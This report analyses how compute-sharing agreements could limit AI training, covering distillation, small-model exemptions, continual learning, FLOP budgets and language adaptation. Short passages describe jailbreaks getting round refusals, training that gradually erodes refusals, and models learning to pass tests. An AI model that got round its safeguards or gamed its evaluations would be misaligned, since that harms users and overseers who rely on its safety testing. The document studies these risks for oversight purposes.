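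*Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites two comparisons between training on another model's answers and using reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek tested both methods on a model with 32 billion weights. The version trained on R1's answers averaged 71.55 across DeepSeek's tests, against 58.45 for the version that had only reinforcement learning. Mistral found a much smaller gap with a model of 24 billion weights, 60.71 against 58.91. Both models are larger than those a small-model exemption would cover, but smaller models probably benefit at least as much from copying, since they solve fewer hard problems unaided and so get fewer rewards to learn from.

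A rule that named only reinforcement learning would leave the recipient free to train a small model to copy a stronger one, which is often the better method. Copying also takes little compute. Assuming DeepSeek's training examples averaged 5,000 tokens, three passes over them with a 7-billion-weight model would take 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 140 hours on one H100 at its rated speed. The recipient needs access to a stronger model, but an inference-only arrangement may well supply one.

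Recent small-model methods often combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) fine-tunes a model and then applies reinforcement learning, choosing different data for each stage, and reports consistent gains in mathematics. The method still relies on a stronger model to write training material and judge answers. The researchers have not yet tested it on larger small models or outside mathematics.

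### How much of the gain is new ability

Higher scores after reinforcement learning don't prove that the model can do something new. It may have occasionally found the right answer before and now find it regularly. Sceptics point out that the original model often catches up with the trained one when it gets many attempts at each problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) is part of this debate. According to its subtitle, reinforcement learning brings only "a few decisions the base model would not make".

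*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports the sceptics. A model with about 8 billion weights solved 91% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning changed just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. A mathematics course can't fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Fine-tuning on examples required changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that training mainly taught Tina a format for reasoning in which it could use knowledge it already had.

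Khatri and colleagues, however, describe ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Its developers reported solution strategies that the original model did not have. Both findings could be right, because ProRL trained for far longer than Tina, and a long run may add to the abilities that a short run draws out.

As with fine-tuning, a provider may have to worry even about training that only draws out an existing ability, depending on how much time and money each attempt takes. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 2% of its attempts. With 64 attempts, it has a 73% chance of at least one success, so a recipient with a reliable checker can already get the answer by inference alone, and reinforcement learning saves time and money. But if each attempt takes a month in a laboratory, raising the success rate from 2% to 60% makes a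 useless model useful.

### The case for exempting small models

The argument for exempting small models is that they stay far below the frontier, take little compute to train and serve harmless purposes, such as tutoring or calculating doses. The ministry's dose calculator fits this description. Training it with 16 rollouts of 1,000 tokens for each of its 10,000 questions would take 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute for the ministry's fine-tune on clinical notes.

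Khatri and colleagues found that more training can't make up for a small model's limits indefinitely. They fitted a curve that relates the share of problems a model solves, R, to the training compute, C:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the 8-billion-weight model, R_max was 0.645 and B was 1.70. At ten times M, the model has made 98% of its possible gain, and further training on the same problems adds almost nothing. A larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the small model's reinforcement-learning compute. Better methods can raise the ceiling, though. One change in numerical precision raised an earlier version's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

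DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, its first large reasoning model. That is about 4% of the 2.66 million H800-hours that Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives for pretraining. Developers have since sharply increased this kind of training, and Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Their own longest run used 100,000 GB200-hours on the 8-billion-weight model. If that run used its chips as efficiently as their shorter runs did, it took around 5 × 10²² FLOP, five times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring.

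A model that is weak in general can be strong in one dangerous field. DeepScaleR is indirect evidence for this, since it beat o1-preview on a mathematics competition with only 1.5 billion weights. Whether the same could happen with a dangerous skill depends partly on how easily the model's attempts can be checked. A program can test whether an attack on software worked, so reinforcement learning could train a small model to find such attacks. A biological design may need a laboratory test, which is slow and expensive to repeat for thousands of rollouts. This suggests that small models trained for cyberattacks are a more immediate concern than those trained for biology, although simulations could narrow the difference.

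Reinforcement learning may also weaken a model's safeguards. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 came from the same pretrained model, but R1 had much more reasoning training. When DeepSeek tested them without external filters on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and V3 36.4%. Other differences in training may explain part of the gap, and both models are very large, so the result may not hold for small ones. A provider should still retest a small model's refusals after reinforcement learning, even when the training tasks are harmless.

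### Small runs as research for large ones

An exemption would also let recipients test methods on small models before using them in a large run elsewhere. DeepSeek's engineers first tried their approach on a model with 30 billion weights, and the promising results gave them the confidence to train one with 660 billion.

Khatri and colleagues ran such experiments more systematically. They compared methods on the 8-billion-weight model, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 16,000 chip-hours, and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then fitted their curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a longer run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The whole study took more than 400,000 chip-hours.

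That prediction extrapolates from a shorter run to a longer one on the same model, not from a small model to a large one. When the researchers trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted a new curve to its first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000. A frontier developer could reuse the recipe, which worked on both models, but the researchers leave to future work any laws that relate results across model sizes. Some lessons also changed with size. The improvement in numerical precision made little difference to the small model once the rest of the recipe was in place, but it helped Scout.

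Very small experiments can even give misleading results. Some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with more, and the starting method became unstable after about 3,500 hours. The researchers usually left the first 1,500 hours out of their fits because the results were too erratic. Those 1,500 hours equal about 3,750 H100-hours at rated speed, three times DeepScaleR's entire run. A limit just high enough for DeepScaleR would therefore prevent this kind of study on an 8-billion-weight model, though a team could still learn something from shorter runs or smaller models.

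How much a provider should worry about small runs depends on its aim. ScaleRL is public, so a recipient can use it without repeating the experiments, and banning small runs would only keep the recipient from finding unpublished improvements. A provider that wants to slow the spread of training skill may think that is reason enough for a ban. If the provider mainly fears that the recipient will train a new frontier model on the shared chips, the limit on large runs already addresses that.

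### What "small" should mean

The number of weights is the easiest measure to check, because it determines the size of the model's file. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes. But a limit on weights alone would allow the 100,000-hour run on the 8-billion-weight model.

Total weights are a safer basis for an exemption than active weights, which are those the model uses for any one token. Scout uses 17 billion of its roughly 109 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of about 670 billion. An exemption for models with up to 40 billion active weights would therefore include R1, which DeepSeek considered comparable to OpenAI's o1.

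A compute limit restricts long runs but ignores what the model could already do, and Tina shows how much an eight-dollar run can draw out of a well-prepared model. A limit based on capability is closer to what a provider cares about, but the ministry would know a model's capability only after training, and the tests are noisy. DeepScaleR and Tina started from the same model, which scored 28.8% in one team's tests and 23.3% in the other's.

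A workable definition could limit models to 10 billion total weights and training to 10²¹ FLOP, including rollouts and any earlier training by the recipient. These illustrative limits would allow the dose calculator, DeepScaleR and the copying job on a 7-billion-weight model, but not the shortest of Khatri and colleagues' design trials, which would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the same count. A yearly limit on the combined FLOP of all exempt runs would stop a recipient from spreading a large research programme over many small models.

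The exemption should also depend on the starting model and the checker, the program that scores the model's answers. A provider can approve starting models as it would for fine-tuning and ask the recipient to file the training problems and the checker. The ministry would file a list of patients and doses, which is easier to judge than the resulting change in 7 billion weights. If the checker rewards the model for breaking into a computer, the job should need individual approval, however small the model is.

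## Continual learning after deployment

In the cases so far, the ministry trains a model first and uses it afterwards. With continual learning, the system keeps learning while people use it, so today's inputs change how it behaves later. Drafters who want to allow inference and restrict training have to decide which kinds of learning are part of ordinary use.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* applies the term "continual learning" to any deployed system that turns its own experience into lasting improvement, whether through memory, revised instructions or new weights. For a provider, these forms differ in what changes and how long the change lasts.

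| Form of learning | What changes | How long the change lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the context window | The prompt | One conversation |
| Memory file | Notes added to later prompts | Until someone deletes them |
| Searchable archive | Stored documents and conversations | Until someone deletes them |
| Trained prefix or cache | Learned numbers stored beside the model | Until someone deletes them |
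| Test-time training | Some of the model's weights | One input |
| Refreshed adapters | A small set of extra weights | Until the next refresh, or longer if the next adapter builds on the last |
| Continuous updates | The model's own weights | Indefinitely, though later updates may overwrite it |

### Learning outside the weights

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. If a doctor pastes a new dosing guideline into a chat, the model can follow it for the rest of the conversation. The server caches its intermediate results for each token so it doesn't have to process the guideline again for every word of the answer. It can delete the cache when the conversation ends.

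A memory file carries information into later conversations. The system writes short notes, for example that a clinic records weight in kilograms, and adds them to future prompts. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, by the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), reports that several AI companies already offered such features in December 2025. A searchable archive works like the ministry's index of treatment guidelines, except that the system can add its own past conversations to the archive.

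A program can also train a cache, much like a learned prefix, by adjusting a small set of numbers until the model answers as if it had a long text in its prompt. According to *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), one such method, Cartridges, sometimes does better than putting the text itself in the prompt. Nobody can read a trained cache, and it comes from the same process as a fine-tune, so a provider should treat it like an adapter rather than written notes.

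### Weights that change for one input

Long inputs are expensive for ordinary models, which compare each new token with every earlier one. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let the model look back over only the last 8,000 tokens and store the rest in its weights. With an input of 128,000 tokens, the method works like this:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
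2. The program measures the error and uses a backward pass to adjust some of the weights in the last quarter of the model's layers.
3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the adjusted weights, and the cycle repeats about 128 times.
4. Once the model has answered, the program restores the original weights for the next input.

Before deployment, the developers train the starting weights so that these updates will help. In a test, a model with 3 billion weights predicted the text of long books slightly better than an ordinary model that compared all the tokens, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. But it was bad at exact recall, finding a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. The ministry therefore shouldn't use this method to look up a patient's allergies.

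Other versions vary in how much compute they use and how much they look like training. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that one update of all the weights on an input of 100,000 tokens takes about as much compute as writing 120,000 tokens. It proposes changing only the weights that determine what each token looks for in the earlier text. The method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) needs no backward pass when the model is in use. It uses a fixed formula to calculate temporary weights from results the model already computed while reading the prompt.

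All these methods use data to choose weights, so they count as training under the definition recommended earlier. However, an inspector who compared the model's files before and after would find no difference. Suppose the ministry's chatbot used Tandon and colleagues' method on the 5 billion tokens it handles each day. The backward passes would add at most about N FLOP per token, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. At that rate, they would pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty starts monitoring, in 29 days without leaving any lasting change in the model.

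Behrouz and colleagues argue that there is no clear border between training and use. They describe pretraining as the same process by which a model learns from its prompt, with the whole pretraining data set as the prompt. That may be right in theory, but an agreement can separate the two without a difference in kind, based on whether any learned numbers are kept after the session.

Temporary weights should be exempt only if the server erases them at the end of each session and sessions have a maximum length. A recipient that saves the weights and loads them in a later session has an altered model. Without a maximum length, an AI agent could work on one task for months and keep its "temporary" weights throughout.

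### Weights that keep their changes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a program trains a low-rank adapter on the list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better lists. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained it further on the lists that had helped most.

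With a model of 7 billion weights, the share of correct answers was:

- 32.7% with no training on the passage;
- 33.5% after training on the passage alone;
- 39.7% after also training on the model's own lists, before reinforcement learning;
- 46.3% with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model;
- 47.0% with the model's own lists after reinforcement learning.

When the model learned 200 passages together, the last figure fell to 43.8%. In a separate test on abstract puzzles, the training settings SEAL chose for itself led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. That test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them after the right training.

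Zweiger and colleagues also found that when the model took in passages one after another, with a new update each time, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though they had not tried to prevent this. This result would matter more to a ministry that wanted its model to learn every night.

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, address forgetting by dividing a model into blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to recent text, while slow ones change rarely and may still hold what a fast block has lost. They converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights to this design by training them on 15 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the larger model. They also tested how well models translated from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, after being given material on them. An ordinary model given the two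 languages in turn lost most of its gains. A model with three extra levels of memory, also given both in turn, did almost as well as the ordinary model did when given each language separately.

That is encouraging, but learning two languages in a row is a much smaller test than learning from years of clinical notes. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, thinks the results do not solve forgetting. He adds that companies rely on fixed weights to build trust, because a model that worked yesterday should still work today.

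### What companies do now

Commercial systems mostly learn through memory. S&P Global (2026) wrote in February that most deployed generative systems don't update their weights during inference. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says the same of frontier models and describes this as fortunate for now. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

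Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, is an exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train the model on which suggestions people accept. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Cursor described the method. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks, Cursor reports a new version every five hours. Each version's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the model learns in frequent training runs rather than during conversations.

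The training compute for such a series adds up quickly. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. If we assume that each new version trains on 2 billion tokens, each would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At one version every five hours, the total would pass 10²² FLOP in less than six days.

### The nightly update

The ministry's version is slower. Each night, its engineers update all 70 billion of the model's weights on 100 million tokens of that day's clinical notes. An update takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is the same as the one-off fine-tune and 1/238 of the 10²² FLOP limit. It adds 6% to the chatbot's daily compute.

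After 238 nights, the updates add up to 9.996 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the next one takes the total past the limit. By then the updates have used nearly 24 billion tokens, more than the 20 billion in the ministry's national-language job. The engineers have done a continued pretraining run in small pieces, and whether they have broken the rule depends on what the limit applies to.

| What the limit of 10²² FLOP applies to | The ministry's total | When the ministry passes it |
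| --- | --- | --- |
| Each run | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Never |
| Any 30 days | 1.3 × 10²¹ | Never |
| Any 365 days | 1.5 × 10²² | On the 239th night |
| All the recipient's training of the model | Grows every night | On the 239th night |
| All training of the model, including pretraining | 6.3 × 10²⁴ at the start | Before the first night |

A limit on single runs is easy to evade. A recipient with about 350 H100s could train for eight hours every night, keep each run just under 10²² FLOP and reach 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, more than half of what it took to pretrain the model. The parties would also have to agree on when a run ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a model that learns all the time has no natural boundary between versions. Its training could count as thousands of tiny runs or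 as one continuous run.

A rolling period avoids that argument if it is long enough. With this limit, a period of 238 nights or less would never restrict the ministry. With a rolling year, the ministry would have to stop after 238 updates and wait 127 nights for the first to drop out of the total. It could instead reduce each update to 65 million tokens and continue indefinitely. A calendar year would be simpler to administer, but a recipient could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January.

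Counting training compute over the model's whole life best reflects how much it may have learned from the recipient, but any fixed limit eventually ends the updates. The engineers could also get around the limit by going back to the original model every night and training it on the last 30 days of notes. That would take 30 times as much compute a night, but no single model would ever receive more than 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP of training from the ministry.

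Counting per model also fails if users get their own versions. Wilf-Townsend expects that continual learning could produce at least as many models as there are users. If the ministry gave each of 1,000 clinics its own adapter and trained each one on 100,000 tokens a night, each adapter would take nearly a thousand years to reach the limit, even though together they would train on as many tokens as before. The total should therefore cover all of a recipient's training on the shared chips.

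### Forbidding persistent weight changes

One possible rule would forbid any change to weights, or to other learned numbers, that outlasts a session. The ministry could keep its memory files, its archive and temporary test-time training, but not the nightly update, refreshed adapters or trained caches. The rule would not require counting FLOPs, and the model in use would remain the one the provider tested.

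A ban on learning after deployment could prohibit some harmless uses. Factories inspect products with cameras and image-recognition software, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a version from MVTec that adapts to changing production conditions. This software can train on ordinary processors, so a ban covering only the shared chips would have little effect on a factory, but a ban covering all the recipient's computers would stop the training.

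A bigger difficulty is that memory outside the weights may give results similar to training. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that their model could already understand when it had the text in front of it. Their best training method raised its accuracy to only 47%, so an archive that supplied the right passage would probably have done better. For facts such as drug doses and clinic addresses, the ministry may lose almost nothing under the ban. But if the recipient can get most of the improvement through memory, the ban also does little to stop the model from becoming more useful for purposes the provider fears.

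Skills may be different, because the ministry can't put 20 billion tokens of national-language text in a prompt, and fetching a few pages at a time doesn't make a model fluent. Direct comparisons with weight updates are scarce. AI Engineer points out that the first version of CL-Bench, a set of tests for continual learning, covered saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads but no method that updates weights. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a system that improves itself could in principle change its weights, its behaviour during inference or the software around the model. This rule blocks only changes to the weights.

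The provider still benefits if the recipient stores what the model learns in memory instead of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can remove a harmful document from an archive, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Memory can also cause harm, however. A memory file that describes every user as a security professional might make the model refuse less often, so the provider should test the model together with its memory.

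### A yearly budget with saved copies

The alternative is to allow lasting updates within a compute budget, such as 10²² FLOP in any 365 days for all the recipient's training. Full nightly updates would exceed this budget by 50%. With adapters, which take 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a night, the ministry could train on 97 million tokens every night and stay just within the budget.

The yearly budget would have to replace the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP in the adapter carve-out sketched earlier, because that limit would let the engineers build on the same adapter for only three nights before starting again from the original model. A separate cap on each update, perhaps also 10²⁰ FLOP, would keep the recipient from using the whole budget on one large job.

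A FLOP budget does not measure what the model learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a coding assistant could lose its refusals without an attack. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a system that learns from their satisfaction may gradually learn to refuse less, even if neither the users nor the operator intend it.

Saved copies help to catch such changes. Saving the full model after every update would take 51 terabytes a year, while saving only the ministry's adapters would take 200 gigabytes. If a test in December found that the model had begun to give dangerous answers, the provider could test the copy from the middle of the year, then the one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. If the fault persisted once it appeared, about nine tests would find the night it began. The ministry could then go back to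 the previous night's copy.

Saved copies also help with continuous testing, where a model may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. If the provider tests a copy, the questions never enter the live system's training data. But copies made for the provider could contain private details about patients, because a model may memorise parts of the notes it trains on.

The two rules suit different aims. A provider that mainly wants to protect safeguards has good reason to forbid lasting changes, since a yearly budget would allow hundreds of them. The budget is enough for a provider that mainly worries about someone training a new frontier model, because nightly updates of this size are a minor concern there.

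### If other models keep learning

Both rules assume that a model with fixed weights is worth having. That is true while the models people pay for also have fixed weights, but this may change. A paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, argues that today's systems depend on human experts to retrain them when conditions change. A wealthy company can hire such experts, but a recipient that needs shared compute may have few, so it would gain more than most from a system that adapts by itself and lose more from a ban.

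If developers built models whose slower blocks kept learning across sessions, a ban on lasting changes would mean supplying a product that others had stopped using. The recipient might have to run these models with part of the design switched off, or not run them at all.

The budget would fail if the chatbot learned permanently from every conversation, because it would train on 5 billion tokens a day instead of 100 million. At 6N FLOP per token, that is 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, enough to use up the yearly budget in five days. A full year would take 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the 10²³ that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for post-training. If the provider raised the budget to that level, it would permit runs large enough to make a model much stronger.

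Continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than better memory, as Wilf-Townsend acknowledges. The provider could also handle some of the learning itself by training and testing a new model every few months and sending it to the recipient. That would keep the ministry's model up to date on medicine in general. For the model to learn from local cases as well, the provider would need the ministry's clinical notes, which the ministry may be unwilling or legally unable to send abroad.

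## Which kinds of training recipients need

Whether the health ministry can leave training to the provider depends on what it wants from the arrangement. Dennis and Manning group the reasons for sharing AI's benefits into three categories: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the leading AI states, such as getting other countries to join safety agreements. Recipients may need to do very little training if they want growth, but a good deal if they want self-determination.

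### Growth, self-determination and cooperation

A country can grow richer from AI without building its own. Dennis and Manning think most people almost certainly won't need to develop their own systems from scratch. But price can be an obstacle. In early 2025, a month's moderate use of a leading model (a million tokens in and a million out) cost about $18, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling fast, and free compute for inference would remove most of the remaining cost. However, most leading models work best in English, so someone may need to adapt them even if a country only wants economic growth.

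Dennis and Manning define self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology independently, in line with its own values and needs. An inference-only arrangement helps a nation adopt AI and perhaps regulate it, but if it forbids all development, it can't satisfy this definition, no matter how many chips the provider supplies.

For cooperation, the recipient needs only enough training to make the agreement worth signing. Too much could backfire. Dennis and Manning cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between two competing states and so tempts the weaker one into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Plenty of inference with a modest amount of training is probably best for this purpose.

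Dennis and Manning also warn that strict conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use only the provider's cloud, can deepen the dependence that sharing was meant to reduce. They compare these with the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which restrictive intellectual-property clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions. The provider could also withdraw the compute. A ministry that has reorganised its clinics around a chatbot may then be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer.

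*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a "dependency dilemma" in which relying on foreign AI invites exploitation but doing without AI leaves a country weak. It proposes that mid-sized economies train frontier models together, sharing the large one-time cost, and that each country then run the models for itself. Under that plan, no country needs to train alone, but all of them have a say in what the models learn. A recipient of inference-only compute can run models but has no say in their training.

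The provider can reply that unrestricted compute would give the recipient the capability that the agreement is supposed to contain. A recipient can use chips supplied for a farming project to train a weapons model, and once it has the weights, the provider can't recall them. Dennis and Manning also worry about misuse and about new competitors who skip safety tests to catch up. They suggest that cloud companies could check whether customers are using shared compute to train high-risk models.

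Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different amounts of training. A recipient that defines self-determination as being able to build its own frontier model wants what the arrangement exists to prevent, and no exemption can settle that disagreement. Teaching an existing model a national language is a much smaller request. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report funded by the Asian Development Bank, recommends public-interest compute for fine-tuning and development as well as inference, and public support for training data in local languages.

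### A test of necessity

A provider could exempt a kind of training from the ban if it meets these conditions:

- The benefit is real, meaning that a test on local material shows an improvement that users would notice.
- No method without training comes close. The alternatives include better prompts, retrieval from a document archive, ordinary software and a larger model.
- The provider can't reasonably do the training on the recipient's behalf.

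The last condition is the most contentious. If the provider promised growth, it makes little difference who runs the training program. But if it promised self-determination, having the provider run the training keeps the recipient dependent and defeats the promise. The parties therefore need to agree first on the purpose of sharing compute. If that purpose includes self-determination, they could drop the last condition for jobs below an agreed size.

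The recipient should have to supply the evidence for the first two conditions, because it has the local material and the people who can judge the answers. A fair comparison would use the strongest model available under the arrangement, with good prompts and a searchable archive. The result would also need an expiry date, since next year's model may not need the training that this year's does.

A public-service assistant in a widely supported language doesn't need further training. The ministry can put its opening hours, forms and treatment guidelines in an archive for the assistant to search, and update them whenever they change. Correcting them would be harder if the model were trained on them.

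### National and regional languages

Language models for particular countries offer the best evidence of what training adds. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting three open models to Hebrew. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting two to the languages of Uganda, which has about 40. *Lius* (2026) describes a much smaller system that translates Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. The table includes BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its word sequences match a human translation.

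| Project | Weights | New text | Estimated FLOP | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dicta-LM, large | 24 billion | 148 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²² | Average of six Hebrew tests | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Dicta-LM, small | 1.7 billion | 148 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²¹ | Average of six Hebrew tests | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Sunflower | 32 billion | 750 million characters | At most 2.3 × 10²⁰ | BLEU, 31 languages | 2.85 | 14.38 |
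| Lius, middle size | Not given | Not given | At most 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | BLEU | 8.77 | 11.63 |

The Dicta-LM estimates use the 6ND rule and cover only continued pretraining. The Sunflower limit comes from eight hours of continued pretraining on eight H200 chips, which have about the same rated speed as H100s. Training Lius took two days on one A100. Its "before" score comes from a model that had already received ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain shows the value of adding linguistic instructions, not of training in general.

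The Hebrew project was the largest. Shmidman and colleagues collected about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew from websites, social media, parliamentary transcripts and books they scanned themselves. They mixed in 30 billion tokens of English to limit forgetting, then trained for a further 18 billion tokens, mostly from long documents they had already used. They had up to 80 H200s, which at rated speed would train the large model in about three days.

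The prompts for both the original and the trained model included a few worked examples, so the table's 6.5-point gain is beyond what those examples provide. Most of it came from questions about Israeli facts, where the score rose from 58.5% to 82.7%. Translation improved from 30.8 to 37.2, while question answering got slightly worse. Retrieval might have supplied many of the missing facts, but these scores don't include a version with retrieval.

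A larger model is another alternative to training. On the leaderboard that Shmidman and colleagues reproduce, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights averages 72.6, practically the same as their 24-billion-weight model. If the provider already supplies a model of that size, the ministry could use it to match the average Hebrew result, though it would still do worse on Israeli facts.

However, the trained model uses about 9.4 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token than the larger Llama. At the ministry's 5 billion tokens a day, the savings would equal the compute used for training in about 45 days. The agreement should state whether an alternative "comes close" if it works equally well but takes three times as much compute to run. A provider that pays for the compute has its own reason to say that such an alternative does not come close.

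Training made a bigger difference in Uganda. Akera and colleagues started with a model that could barely translate most of the country's languages. Little of the text they needed was online, so they digitised out-of-print books, school textbooks and dictionaries, and used Bible translations in 28 languages. After continued pretraining, they trained a rank-16 adapter on translations and conversations. Finally, they used pairs of better and worse answers to reduce invented facts and endless repetition.

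The comparison of Sunflower with commercial models that were given only a prompt also used chrF. This metric compares sequences of characters and suits languages that build long words out of many parts. Its scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Into English | From English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunflower, 32 billion weights | 0.435 | 0.357 |
| Sunflower, 14 billion weights | 0.419 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 |
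| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 |

Sunflower did best in 24 of the 31 languages. Its advantage is clearest when translating into the local language, although the larger Sunflower model and Gemini had similar BLEU scores in that direction, at 7.6 and 7.8. Better handling of the local language can determine whether a service works at all. When a user asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, the smaller Sunflower model explained how, but ChatGPT misinterpreted the question as being about a distance in kilometres.

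On a test of general knowledge in three African languages, the larger Sunflower model scored 41.7% and GPT-4o scored 64.8%. Volunteers also found that Sunflower would answer questions about things that don't exist. A health ministry might therefore do better to use Sunflower to translate a patient's question into English for a stronger model, then translate the answer back. That would require no training beyond what Akera and colleagues have already done.

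Some languages need no such project. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested newer models on pandemic-related texts. In English-to-Swahili translation, GPT-5.4 scored 33.5 BLEU with only a prompt, compared with 36.5 for Google's translation service. The gap was wider in Bengali, where Microsoft's service scored 21.5 and the best prompted model scored 16.6. BLEU scores aren't comparable between languages, but within one language they can show whether prompting falls short. An exemption should therefore apply to named languages, and the parties should review the list as models improve.

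Adapting a language model doesn't require rebuilding it. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) describes adding Nepali word pieces to two models' vocabularies before training them on a gigabyte each of Nepali and English. Both models predicted Nepali best with their original vocabularies. Modest hardware can also be enough. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes using four H100s to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the project's whole text collection, keeping the model's original vocabulary.

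### Whether the provider could do the training

Sunflower's training text would fit on a memory stick, so the Ugandan team could have sent it to a provider, which could have run the eight-hour training job and returned the model. For published books and newspapers, the provider can usually do the training itself if the copyright holders agree.

Akera and colleagues argue that a local team does better work because it can find partners such as radio stations and notice mistakes that outsiders would miss. That is a good reason to leave the data and testing to Ugandans, but it doesn't settle who should operate the chips. A more practical difficulty is that one training run is rarely enough. The team's results depended heavily on the learning rate and the number of examples per step. Early versions of the model repeated the user's instruction or continued with the previous topic, and the team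 had to change the training to fix this. If the team has to wait for a foreign engineer before every attempt, a week's work could take months.

The provider could meet much of recipients' need for training by offering a training service. The recipient would upload text and choose the settings, while the provider's software ran the job and kept the weights. Local engineers would get quick results and practice in training, but the provider could still withdraw the model, so the service would suit a recipient that wants a translation model better than one that wants independence from the provider.

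A language exemption should also require the provider to test the finished model's safeguards in the new language, with speakers of that language, before the ministry uses it. Shmidman and colleagues filtered refusals out of the conversations they used to turn their models into chatbots. That probably makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, but it may also give the model fewer examples of when to refuse.

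### Speech, medicine, farming and weather

Many patients would rather speak than type, and prompting and retrieval are of little help if speech recognition software can't recognise their words. Akera and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, for ten Ugandan languages. They then used it to transcribe more than 500 hours of talk shows from the radio station Simba FM to get more text for Sunflower.

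Such jobs need little compute. If a speech recogniser has 1.5 billion weights and splits each second of speech into 50 pieces, three training passes over 1,000 hours of recordings would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is a little over a sixth of what the ministry would need to train an adapter on its clinical notes. A provider could train on radio programmes as easily as the recipient could, but privacy law may keep recordings of patients' calls in the country.

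The need for training varies more among medical tools. One of the ministry's two invented projects, training a dose calculator by reinforcement learning, is unnecessary. An ordinary program can do the calculation, and the language model can call it when it needs a number. The program is easier to check and won't occasionally get the arithmetic wrong.

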